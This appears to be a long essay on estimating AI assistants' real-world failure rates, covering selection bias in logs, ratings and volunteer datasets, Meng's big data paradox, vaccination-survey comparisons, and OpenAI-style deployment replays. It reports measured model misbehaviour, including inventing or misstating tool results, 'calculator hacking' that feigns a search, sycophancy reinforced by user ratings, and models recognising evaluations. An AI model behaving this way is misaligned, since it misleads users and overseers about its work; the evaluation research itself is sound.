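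It is uncertain whether people seeking emotional support opt out more often, as the example assumes. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a survey of US adults, examines how such engagement relates to controls like anonymous chats and training opt-outs. Conversations with people in distress could instead be overrepresented in the log, because sharing is on by default and someone in distress is unlikely to open the settings menu.

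The log can also change while use stays the same. Williams and colleagues warn that privacy updates may alter which data are available. If the company in the example made its opt-out button more prominent and half of the support conversations still in the log disappeared, the logged failure rate would fall from 0.34% to 0.25%, and the assistant would appear to have improved.

Published usage statistics also leave people out, which matters to evaluators who use them to estimate each group's share of users. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues drew 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. According to United Nations University, the study excluded business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who was not logged in. Its finding that 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection therefore describes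 only logged-in adults on consumer plans. Teenagers may well use ChatGPT differently, and so may people who avoid logging in because of what they want to ask.

A survey inside the product can miss people too. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) surveyed users through an 11-question pop-up that appeared only on the web interface. Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, was at first available only on mobile devices, so anyone who talked to ChatGPT on a phone and never opened the website could not answer. Users who did see the pop-up could ignore it. The survey therefore had both a coverage gap and a nonresponse problem, on a subject where voice users might differ from people who type.

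### Volunteers

Outside evaluators without access to a company's logs often use conversations that people have agreed to make public. WildChat, the collection behind the LENS study, is among the most widely used. The paper introducing it, *WildChat* (2024), lists several reasons for caution. The chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models, so most users probably work in or near IT. Links to it circulated in certain Reddit communities, whose members may be overrepresented. Users did not have to register, and anonymity may attract people who want to write things they would avoid elsewhere. *Trust No Bot* (2024) similarly suggests that the way WildChat collected its data gave people an incentive to use the chatbot for sensitive or disallowed tasks.

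A failure rate from WildChat could thus be too high for disallowed content. It could easily be too low for harms that build up over weeks of personal use, because the data contain few returning users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in the enlarged version of WildChat, nearly 95% of some 2.6 million users have only one conversation and around 99% have fewer than ten. Almost none of them resemble the heavy users in the running example, who have 32 conversations a week. Some of this shortage may be an artefact, since someone whose internet address changes will look like several people.

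Some of WildChat's "users" may be programs. When Hicke and Tomlinson prepared the enlarged version of the dataset for analysis, they removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. They also discarded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the non-conversational traffic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that nobody has a clear picture of the age, gender or income of WildChat's users, so evaluators cannot compare them with ChatGPT's users on these points. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat still supports rough forecasts of ChatGPT's failure rates.

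Researchers can instead ask people to donate their whole chat history. *Bowling with ChatGPT* collected histories from 300 people on Prolific, a paid research panel, each of whom had at least 100 conversations. The donated conversations were nearly twice as long on average as WildChat's and show how use develops over time. But the entry requirement excludes light users, and people with embarrassing or painful histories may be the least willing to share them. The selection problem is more obvious in ShareGPT, an older collection of individual ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension. People presumably share the replies that amused or impressed them.

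People go to voting sites such as Chatbot Arena to evaluate models. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and ranks them. As a result, conversations there are shorter than those in WildChat and include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Someone looking for comfort after a bereavement has little reason to ask two anonymous models and vote on the result. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Kaur used to represent ordinary queries, comes from this site and so leans towards people testing chatbots, though this probably does not overturn Kaur's comparison with the safety benchmarks.

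### Ratings, complaints and flags

Companies can collect ratings from their own users at almost no cost, but the share of thumbs-down clicks is a biased estimate of the failure rate. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that people tend to click when something has delighted them or, far more often, when something has broken. The chance that a conversation gets a rating therefore depends on its quality, which is what the evaluator wants to estimate. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

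To test how large the error could become, the paper uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, and treats GPT-4's scores of the answers as the truth. Its simulated users gave feedback more readily on some topics, and more readily when dissatisfied. The plain average of their feedback missed the true share of satisfactory answers by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the simulated bias. This shows how large the error would be if real users behaved like the simulated ones. The paper also cites a live system where ratings put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. That example deserves less weight because the 83% is not a direct measurement and comes from an earlier filing by the same authors.

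Ratings do not contain the information needed to undo the distortion. For example, 1,000 conversations might receive 10 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. This could happen if half the conversations were good and 2% of users clicked regardless of their experience. It could also happen if 90% were good, and 1.1% of satisfied users clicked compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. Because both explanations predict the same clicks, Morandi and Viswanathan could choose between such explanations only by adding outside assumptions about how readily users click. Their estimates came within 4 to 13 points of the truth with these assumptions, while every version of their model without them missed by 22 to 33 points. An error of four points may be tolerable for a general measure of satisfaction, but it is ten times the company's 0.4% limit.

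Real ratings can show the same effect on a smaller scale. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every reply they received, so the true average was known. They sampled replies the user had rejected at about twice the rate of the others. The estimated average satisfaction was wrong, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. In samples of 5%, the correlation between a reply's rating and its chance of selection was only 0.029, too weak to notice by looking at the data. The paper adds that complaints, flags and a reviewer's attention usually select conversations in the same uncontrolled way.

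Users can also reward a failure. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal, and the model became sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI later wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. Someone whose delusion the assistant has just confirmed may well press thumbs-up. This is the third row of the rating table above, where failed conversations get fewer ratings than good ones and the measured failure rate is far too low.

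Many users say nothing when an AI system fails them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model annotate 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure, under a broad definition that includes plausible answers to a slightly different question from the one the user meant. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of trouble. A monitoring system that relied on complaints, corrections or negative sentiment would have caught only 12%.

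That 79% needs qualifying because most of the conversations consisted of a single message and a reply, so the user had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations the silent share fell to about 50%, which is still too high for complaints to serve as a measure of the failure rate. Newer models given a sample of the old prompts failed far less often, though most of their failures were still invisible. But this test used only single-turn conversations, and no user saw the new replies, so it is weak evidence about whether people today would complain.

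Surveys shown inside a product add their own distortions. Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, report that LinkedIn users who dislike a redesign are more likely to answer a survey in the new version than in the old one, which makes the new version look worse than it is. They also note that frequent users enter the sample more often. If the assistant in the running example asked for a rating after a random 1% of conversations, about 27% of the heavy support users would see the request in a week, against 2% of the light ones. This works for estimating a rate per conversation but not a rate per person. LinkedIn also waits a while before surveying the same person again, and under simple random sampling this rule gradually shifted the sample towards light users.

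User feedback is still useful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that language models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they had access to users' objections, but AI judges often failed to recognise the improvement. Complaints can therefore help evaluators find kinds of failure that an automated grader would miss.

### Checks an evaluator can run

The simplest check is to count conversations before and after each exclusion. A company usually knows how many conversations its product had, even when it may not read them. In the example, removing users who do not share data would reduce the count from 100,000 a week to 90,000. Evaluators can use that drop to calculate $u$, the uncovered share in the coverage formula. They should publish the count for every step, because a single total would not show which exclusion removed the most conversations.

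They can then compare the included and excluded accounts on whatever totals the privacy terms allow: conversations per week, replies per conversation, time of day, country, plan and how long people stay. Sarig and colleagues likewise begin by comparing a sample with its target on characteristics known for both. If the 10,000 missing conversations all came from the heavy support users described earlier, they would average 30 replies each, against 6 in the log. The evaluators could see, without reading any conversations, that a particular kind of user was missing. Similar totals would be less informative, because two groups can write equally often and at equal length about different things.

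Evaluators can sometimes learn about people who opt out from their earlier conversations. On ChatGPT, the opt-out applies to new conversations, so a log may still contain what someone wrote before opting out. Where the terms permit, evaluators could grade these earlier conversations separately. If the assistant failed in 3% of them and in 0.3% of the rest, the people who leave the log would clearly differ from those who stay. The comparison can still understate the difference, since someone may opt out just before raising a subject they want to keep private.

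Evaluators who rely on user ratings can compare the share of conversations rated in each topic. Morandi and Viswanathan treat large differences between topics as direct evidence of selection, and survey researchers use balance measures called R-indicators for a similar purpose. Equal shares do not rule out selection, however, because failed conversations may draw more ratings within every topic. For a more informative check, evaluators can grade a random sample of a few hundred unrated conversations and see whether the assistant fails in them as often as in the rated ones. If failures are rare, a sample of this size will reveal only a large difference.

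It also helps to calculate what failure rate in the missing conversations would change the decision. In the example, logged use contributes 0.31 points to the overall failure rate and the company's limit is 0.4%, which leaves 0.09 points for the missing tenth. The assistant exceeds the limit if it fails in more than 0.9% of the missing conversations. In the log, it fails in 2% of support conversations and 0.1% of general work. Even if the missing support conversations failed no more often than the logged ones, and all the other missing conversations were general work, the assistant would stay within the limit only if fewer than about 42% of the missing conversations concerned health or emotional support. A company would have trouble arguing that the share was that low if it found long, frequent conversations among its excluded accounts.

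## Why a larger sample does not repair selection

Grading more conversations from the company's log does not correct the estimated failure rate. The assistant fails in 0.71% of all conversations but in 0.34% of the logged ones, so a larger sample from the log only measures the 0.34% more precisely. Evaluators who doubt a failure rate usually want to grade more conversations, which works if they sample randomly from all use.

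| Logged conversations graded | Typical number of failures | Typical upper limit | Chance that the limit is at or above the true 0.71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.77% | About two in three |
| 10,000 | 34 | 0.45% | Less than one in 1,000 |
| All 90,000 in a week | 310 | 0.38% | None |

With 10,000 graded conversations, the company would typically not release the assistant, because 0.45% is above its 0.4% limit. After grading the whole log, it would release an assistant that fails nearly twice as often as its limit allows. The bias is the same in every row, but the margin of error around the biased estimate shrinks until it no longer includes the true rate. Meng (2018) calls this the big data paradox in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

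### Meng's identity

Suppose the target population has $N$ conversations and the evaluators record $n$ of them, a fraction $f = n/N$. Let $I$ be 1 for a recorded conversation and 0 for any other, and let $y$ be 1 for a failure and 0 for a good conversation. The failure rate among recorded conversations is the population average of $I \times y$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the true rate gives

$$\bar{y}_n - \bar{y}_N = \frac{\overline{Iy} - f\,\bar{y}_N}{f} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(I, y)}{f}.$$

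This resembles the earlier formula for nonresponse bias, except that it uses whether each conversation entered the data instead of its chance of entering, which makes it exact. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $I$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. If $r$ is the correlation between $I$ and $y$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $y$, the error becomes

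$$\bar{y}_n - \bar{y}_N = r \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma .$$

Meng calls $r$ the data defect correlation. The square root depends on the share of the population in the data, and $\sigma$ measures how much the outcome varies. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any dataset, however the cases got into it, as long as the graders judged the recorded cases correctly.

For the company's full log, $n$ is 90,000 and $N$ is 100,000, so the square root is 1/3. With a true failure rate of 0.71%, $\sigma$ is about 0.084. The error is −0.37 percentage points, so $r$ is about −0.13. $r$ is negative because failed conversations are less likely than good ones to be in the log.

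Random sampling works because it keeps $r$ tiny. Chance still produces some correlation in any one draw, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.003 for a population of 100,000 conversations and 0.0001 for 100 million. If people in the larger population opted out for the same reasons, the log's correlation would still be −0.13 and its error would still be 0.37 points. That error would be about 1,300 times what random sampling typically produces, compared with about 40 times in the smaller population.

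### How many random conversations a log is worth

The identity also shows how large a random sample would be equally accurate. A simple random sample of $m$ cases has an expected squared error of about $\sigma^2/m$, if $m$ is a small part of the population. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} = r^2\,\frac{1-f}{f}\,\sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{r^2}.$$

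This is the effective sample size. It accounts for bias, whereas the better-known version by the statistician Leslie Kish measures only the precision lost to unequal weights. For the full log it is about 528. If the evaluators graded only 10,000 logged conversations, it would be about 516, after allowing for chance. Grading the other 80,000 would add about as much information as grading a dozen random conversations. Even 528 random conversations would be too few for the company's decision, because a test with no failures would still give an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate.

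The comparison covers only the size of the error, not its direction. Averaging several random samples helps because they err in both directions, but the failure rate from this log is too low every week, so averaging the weeks would not correct it.

Meng's best-known example is the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose the late polls had together reached 1% of the 231.6 million eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Meng estimated $r$ by comparing unweighted answers to a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, with each state's election results. For Donald Trump's support, $r$ averaged about −0.005. The effective sample size is then $(0.01/0.99)/0.005^2$, or about 400. A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 0.06 points for a random sample of 2.3 million.

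In an evenly split electorate, this correlation means about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Pollsters would hardly notice the difference, but it lowers Trump's measured share from 50% to 47.5%. The figure of 400 is illustrative because the 2.3 million is a rough guess and pollsters weight responses, which may reduce the correlation.

The state results are firmer evidence. The usual 95% intervals contained Trump's share in only three of 51 contests. The errors, measured in standard errors, grew with the number of voters, as the identity predicts for a steady correlation. For Hillary Clinton, the correlations centred on zero, the intervals contained her share in 26 contests, and the errors showed no clear trend with the number of voters. The same respondents were much better evidence about Clinton than about Trump. Similarly, a log may give a sound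 estimate of how often an assistant writes faulty code but a poor estimate of how often it fails people in distress.

When failures are rare, even a small correlation can reflect severe selection. For the sample of 10,000 logged conversations, $r$ is about −0.015, and it would have been only −0.028 if the sample had contained no failures at all.

### The vaccination surveys

Researchers could check large surveys of Covid vaccination against official figures because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three online surveys of US adults with counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The largest, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 answers a week. By May 2021 its estimate of the share of adults with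 at least one dose was 70%, 17 percentage points above the official 53%, according to Harvard (2021). The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with 75,000 answers per wave, was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos of about 1,000 people was 4 points too high, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's counts may be wrong too, but a 5% error in them would still leave the Facebook survey at least 14 points too high.

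In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for India. They checked the Indian edition of the Facebook survey and a smaller telephone survey by the polling organisation CVoter against the government's vaccination records. They also recalculated the US figures for a period when vaccination had reached similar levels.

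| Survey | Answers | Average overestimate | Median correlation | Median effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US | 250,000 a week | 11.6 points | 0.0079 | 15 |
| Axios-Ipsos, US | 1,000 a wave | 1.4 points | About 0 | 859 |
| Facebook, India | 25,000 a week | 36.8 points | 0.0040 | 2 |
| CVoter, India | 2,700 a week | 14.3 points | 0.0005 | 9 |

The Indian Facebook survey had about half the correlation of the US one but three times the error, because it reached a much smaller fraction of a larger population. After weighting, 66% of its respondents were men, compared with 52% of Indian adults, and 74% had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults.

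Small samples can be inaccurate too. CVoter began with a random sample, but only 55% of people responded, and its weights evidently did not correct for those who didn't. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found errors from −10.7 to +17.8 percentage points, with a median absolute error of 9.8 points.

Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting in the US. The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree and did not weight by education, but the Household Pulse survey weighted by both education and race, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, which the Facebook survey also used, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time.

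### The reply from the Facebook survey's researchers

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, two of the researchers who ran the Facebook survey, replied to a preprint of the US study. They accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination but rejected the preprint's conclusion that the survey's 250,000 answers held no more usable information than 20 from a random sample.

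The survey's designers wanted to detect local changes quickly, and a steady bias need not prevent that. The survey could also rank the 50 states by vaccination rate, which a sample of 20 people cannot do. In late March 2021 its ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's, but a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to agree even that well, because the states' rates were still close together. By early May the agreement was strong.

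They also argue that the correlation can rise while the survey stays the same. In their example, people in one half of the population are twice as likely to be vaccinated as people in the other half, and four times as likely to answer. The survey shows 18% when the true rate is 15%, and 72% when the true rate reaches 60%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12 and the correlation has roughly tripled, although nobody has become more or less likely to answer. The rising correlation that Bradley and colleagues found therefore doesn't prove that the sample was getting worse, as they acknowledge.

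The last objection is that $r$ reflects wrong answers as well as selection, because researchers calculate it from the total error. If an intimidating interviewer made everyone in a perfectly random sample claim to be vaccinated, the calculated correlation would be large without any selection. Selection and wrong answers can also cancel out. Suppose half the population is vaccinated, only vaccinated people answer, and half of them misread the question and say they are unvaccinated. The survey then gives the correct 50%, and the calculated correlation is zero despite extreme selection. In AI evaluation, a grader who overlooks failures would distort $r$ in the same way.

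Yang and colleagues later tested the claim about trends. In the US, the Facebook survey had a median effective sample size of 10,113 for the weekly change in the vaccination rate and 15 for the vaccination rate itself. In India the figures were 1,922 and 2. The US survey also measured the gap between women's and men's vaccination rates better than the overall rate, though it estimated the gap at 5 percentage points when the true gap was 7.

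These results support the reply, but Bradley and colleagues were also right that the survey overstated the rise in vaccination. Its estimate of a single week's change was typically off by only 0.7 points, but the errors were mostly in the same direction, so they added up. Over about 14 weeks, the official rate rose from 16% to 62%, while the survey's estimate rose from 21% to 77%. The survey exaggerated the increase by about a fifth, as the one in Reinhart and Tibshirani's example would.

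The objection that some people misreported their vaccination status is harder to settle. The Axios-Ipsos poll worded its question differently and let people say they knew someone else who was vaccinated, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Nobody had tested the different wordings on the same population, so selection may account for less of the 17-point error than the correlation suggests.

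A risk guarantee depends on the failure rate itself, not only on its trend. If an update halved the assistant's failure rate in every kind of use, the logged rate would fall from 0.34% to 0.17% and the true rate from 0.71% to about 0.36%. The evaluators would correctly report that failures had halved, but before the update they would have wrongly reported that the assistant met the 0.4% limit. Even the trend is reliable only while the same kinds of people stay in the log.

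### The same effect in rated conversations

Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the paradox on AI conversations with their PRISM simulation, which favoured the replies users had rejected. Users rated those replies 54.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 81.7 for the ones they chose. The resulting bias was similar to that of a typical opt-in online panel.

For a 5% sample of about 3,400 replies, the correlation of 0.029 gives an effective sample size of $(0.05/0.95)/0.029^2$, or about 63. As the researchers sampled more replies, the bias persisted, while the 95% intervals narrowed and contained the true averages less often. Adding an AI judge's predicted ratings would not have solved the problem, because the judge's errors on the sampled replies were not typical of its errors on the others.

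Under the formula, the effective sample size grows with the fraction sampled only if the correlation stays fixed. In the simulation, the relative chances of selection stayed fixed instead, so the bias stayed about the same and the correlation had to grow. A 20% sample would contain nearly 13,700 replies, but the correlation would be about 0.063 and the effective sample size would still be about 63.

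### Finding an outside benchmark

All of these correlations come from comparing a sample with a known answer. Evaluators cannot calculate $r$ from the sample alone, because every case in it has $I = 1$, and a correlation requires both variables to vary. The company would find the same 310 failures in its log whether the 10,000 missing conversations contained 34 failures, which would make $r$ zero, or 400, which would make it −0.13. If evaluators could calculate $r$ from the log, they could also calculate their error and subtract it.

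An AI developer has no official count of failures, but it may have a complete count of a related event. Suppose the assistant displays a helpline message in 5% of conversations about health or emotional support, and the privacy terms let the developer count these messages without reading the conversations. The developer would count 1,000 messages in all 100,000 conversations (1%) but only 500 in the 90,000 logged ones (0.56%). The identity then gives a correlation of about −0.13 between a conversation being logged and its containing a helpline message, which is clear evidence that the log underrepresents people in distress.

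If failures had the same correlation, the true failure rate would be about 0.72%. This is close to the actual 0.71% only because the two correlations in the example happen to be nearly equal. The results for Trump and Clinton show how much correlations can differ within one survey. Meng suggests using correlations from similar studies to set a plausible range. In the example, any correlation for failures more negative than about −0.026 would put the true rate above the company's 0.4% limit. The helpline correlation is five times as strong, so the company would need a good reason to believe that failures were different.

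Yang and colleagues had no official count of vaccine hesitancy, so they estimated it from official vaccination counts and the relationship between the two. With this correction, the effective sample size of the Facebook survey's hesitancy estimate rose from 13 to 7,896. This is weak evidence for the method because the hesitancy figures they used as the benchmark relied on the same regression model as the corrected estimate.

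Counts of automated safety flags or reported errors could also serve as benchmarks if they include the conversations missing from the log. The company should apply the same detector to logged and unlogged conversations, or a difference between detectors could be mistaken for selection. Next month's log would not work as a benchmark because it leaves out the same people.

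## Testing a new model on logged conversations

Before a company releases a new model, it has no logs of how people use it, but it can test the model on messages that real users sent to the previous one. OpenAI published a method for doing this in June 2026, which it calls deployment simulation. The new model answers the logged messages, and evaluators grade the replies to forecast its failure rate. The company can check the forecast after release. OpenAI piloted the method before it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and has used it on several models since.

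### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. The evaluators draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each message they keep the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and discard what came later.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to the live product as the evaluators can make it.
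3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the evaluators were not yet tracking.
4. The evaluators fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count the bad replies. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the evaluators apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

This method evaluates individual replies, but the company's limit in the running example applies to conversations. The 500 heavy users would also supply 57% of the prefixes, the same as their share of messages. The company could instead sample whole conversations, replay every user message in them, and count a conversation as failed if any new reply is bad. That requires about eight times as many replies per conversation.

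Williams and colleagues used 1.3 million conversations, about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine concerned misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results, and awareness of being tested. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the final reply in each conversation. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at its outcomes.

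### Forecasts against outcomes

The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content, and the hard prompts predicted 7. Extremism accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. No model failed any hard prompt about extremism, so these prompts predicted no change all three times, which counts as a miss. Without extremism, the replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

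Large changes matter most to a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which changes will be large. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new forecast belongs to the group in which the method did well.

Predicting the rate itself is harder than predicting its direction. These are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
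|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting made-up information as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The replay predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate. Assuming the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

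OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. If the company in the running example forecast a failure rate of 0.3% with this median error, the true rate could be 0.2%, or it could be 0.45%, which is above the company's limit. Half of all errors would be larger than the median. Forecasts and outcomes correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some of that correlation reflects stable differences between the categories. For example, sexual content was far more common than extremism with every model, which a forecaster could have predicted without replaying any conversations.

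Assuming that nothing will change is a surprisingly strong alternative. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the actual count of $K$ bad replies out of $N$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big].$$

The replays had the lower (better) score in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average over all 20 was slightly worse than that of the simplest possible forecast, which reuses GPT-5.2's old rates. Common behaviours dominate this average, because a twofold error at 300 per 100,000 adds about 60 times as much to the score as one at 5 per 100,000. The replays did much better on tool results and much worse on made-up information, which almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. The replays came closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in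 only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

Replaying logged conversations with a new model can sometimes reveal a new kind of failure, which failure rates from older models cannot. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues showed retrospectively that their audit would have caught it before release. That is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new misalignment would occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, and their audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour that common would typically appear about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects anything that appears ten times, but there is little evidence that it does. OpenAI doesn't expect the replays to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, though oversampling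 risky conversations might make some rarer behaviours measurable.

### The registered test

Researchers who compare several forecasts after seeing the outcomes can easily settle on a flattering comparison. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replays more realistic, which changed the forecasts. They filed an amendment on April 20 with the same categories, measurement period and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind to them, though they no longer came entirely before the release.

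The researchers found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. A programming error had made the forecasts for the hard prompts too weak, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up information as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The results at each stage were as follows.

| Version of the forecasts | Better than hard prompts | p-value | Better than old rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
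| March 6, before release | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

The p-values for the hard prompts come from reversing the signs of the category results in every possible combination. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 of them produce an average at least as favourable to the replays as the final one, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

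That figure is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory. In a confirmatory test, researchers settle the whole analysis before they see the outcomes, and the team made two corrections afterwards. Both corrections made their own method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect them of tuning the result, but people who know the outcome may search harder for some mistakes than for others. The only forecasts the team made entirely before the release gave a p-value of 0.13.

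The hard prompts were also a rather weak baseline in this test. They don't measure how often a model fails in use, so the researchers had to estimate that rate from the scores, using a line fitted to just three earlier models in each category. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. A better conversion might have narrowed the gap. The evidence that replays forecast better than hard prompts is therefore suggestive, and strongest for the direction of large changes.

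### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages from the ones in the old log. It can also fail because the replay environment differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran an extra replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. If $r(5.4)$ is the actual rate, $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's log, and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ is the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, then

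$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares real use with a replay of the same conversations, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The second compares two replays that differ only in their prefixes.

Suppose a company forecasts 30 bad replies per 100,000, the replay on the new model's own log gives 40, and the actual rate is 80. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.7. The environment accounts for a factor of 2 and the changed prefixes for a factor of 1.3. The two errors can also cancel. If the forecast had been 75, it would have been close to the actual rate, but only because the changed prefixes nearly halved the rate and the environment doubled it.

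For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. If the replays had been perfectly faithful, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. They see the environment's role as good news, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than anyone can predict what users will ask. But a factor of 2.5 is not a small error. It is close to the factor of 2.3 in the running example, where the wrong mix of users made a failure rate of 0.51% look like 0.22%.

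Evaluators can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the old model on its own log and comparing the result with what the model actually did. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, this check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. OpenAI now forecasts by replaying both the old and the new model on the same prefixes and comparing the two replays, so that any distortion common to both cancels out. Using this method, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

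But the distortion may differ between the two models. OpenAI suspected in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that removing personal details from the logs had led the grader to see made-up facts where there were none, and that this might have affected the two models differently. If so, comparing the replays would show a change that users never experience.

A company can easily lose the ability to do the fifth step, checking the forecast. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it had changed its replay software so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. A company that wants to know how accurate its forecasts are should keep the software and graders it used to make them until it has measured the real rates.

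Prefixes from a long window cover more seasons and more kinds of use, while those from the latest weeks are probably closer to what people will ask next. Williams and colleagues chose long windows and later had doubts. They found that in a typical category, a single model's failure rate varied more from week to week than failure rates differed between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. This suggests that recent weeks would forecast better, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which could have changed the rates even if users behaved the same.

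A long window of logged conversations can be stale. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from December 11 to January 31, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4's outcomes from March 12 to 26. The window therefore included the winter break, when schoolwork questions halved in the Rutgers panel, and ended nearly six weeks before the period it was supposed to represent. A company could replay the two halves of its log separately. If the forecasts differ a lot, it should trust the later half more and widen the margin of error.

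### Replaying agents

Replayed conversations look real to the model, which reduces the risk that it behaves well only because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests.

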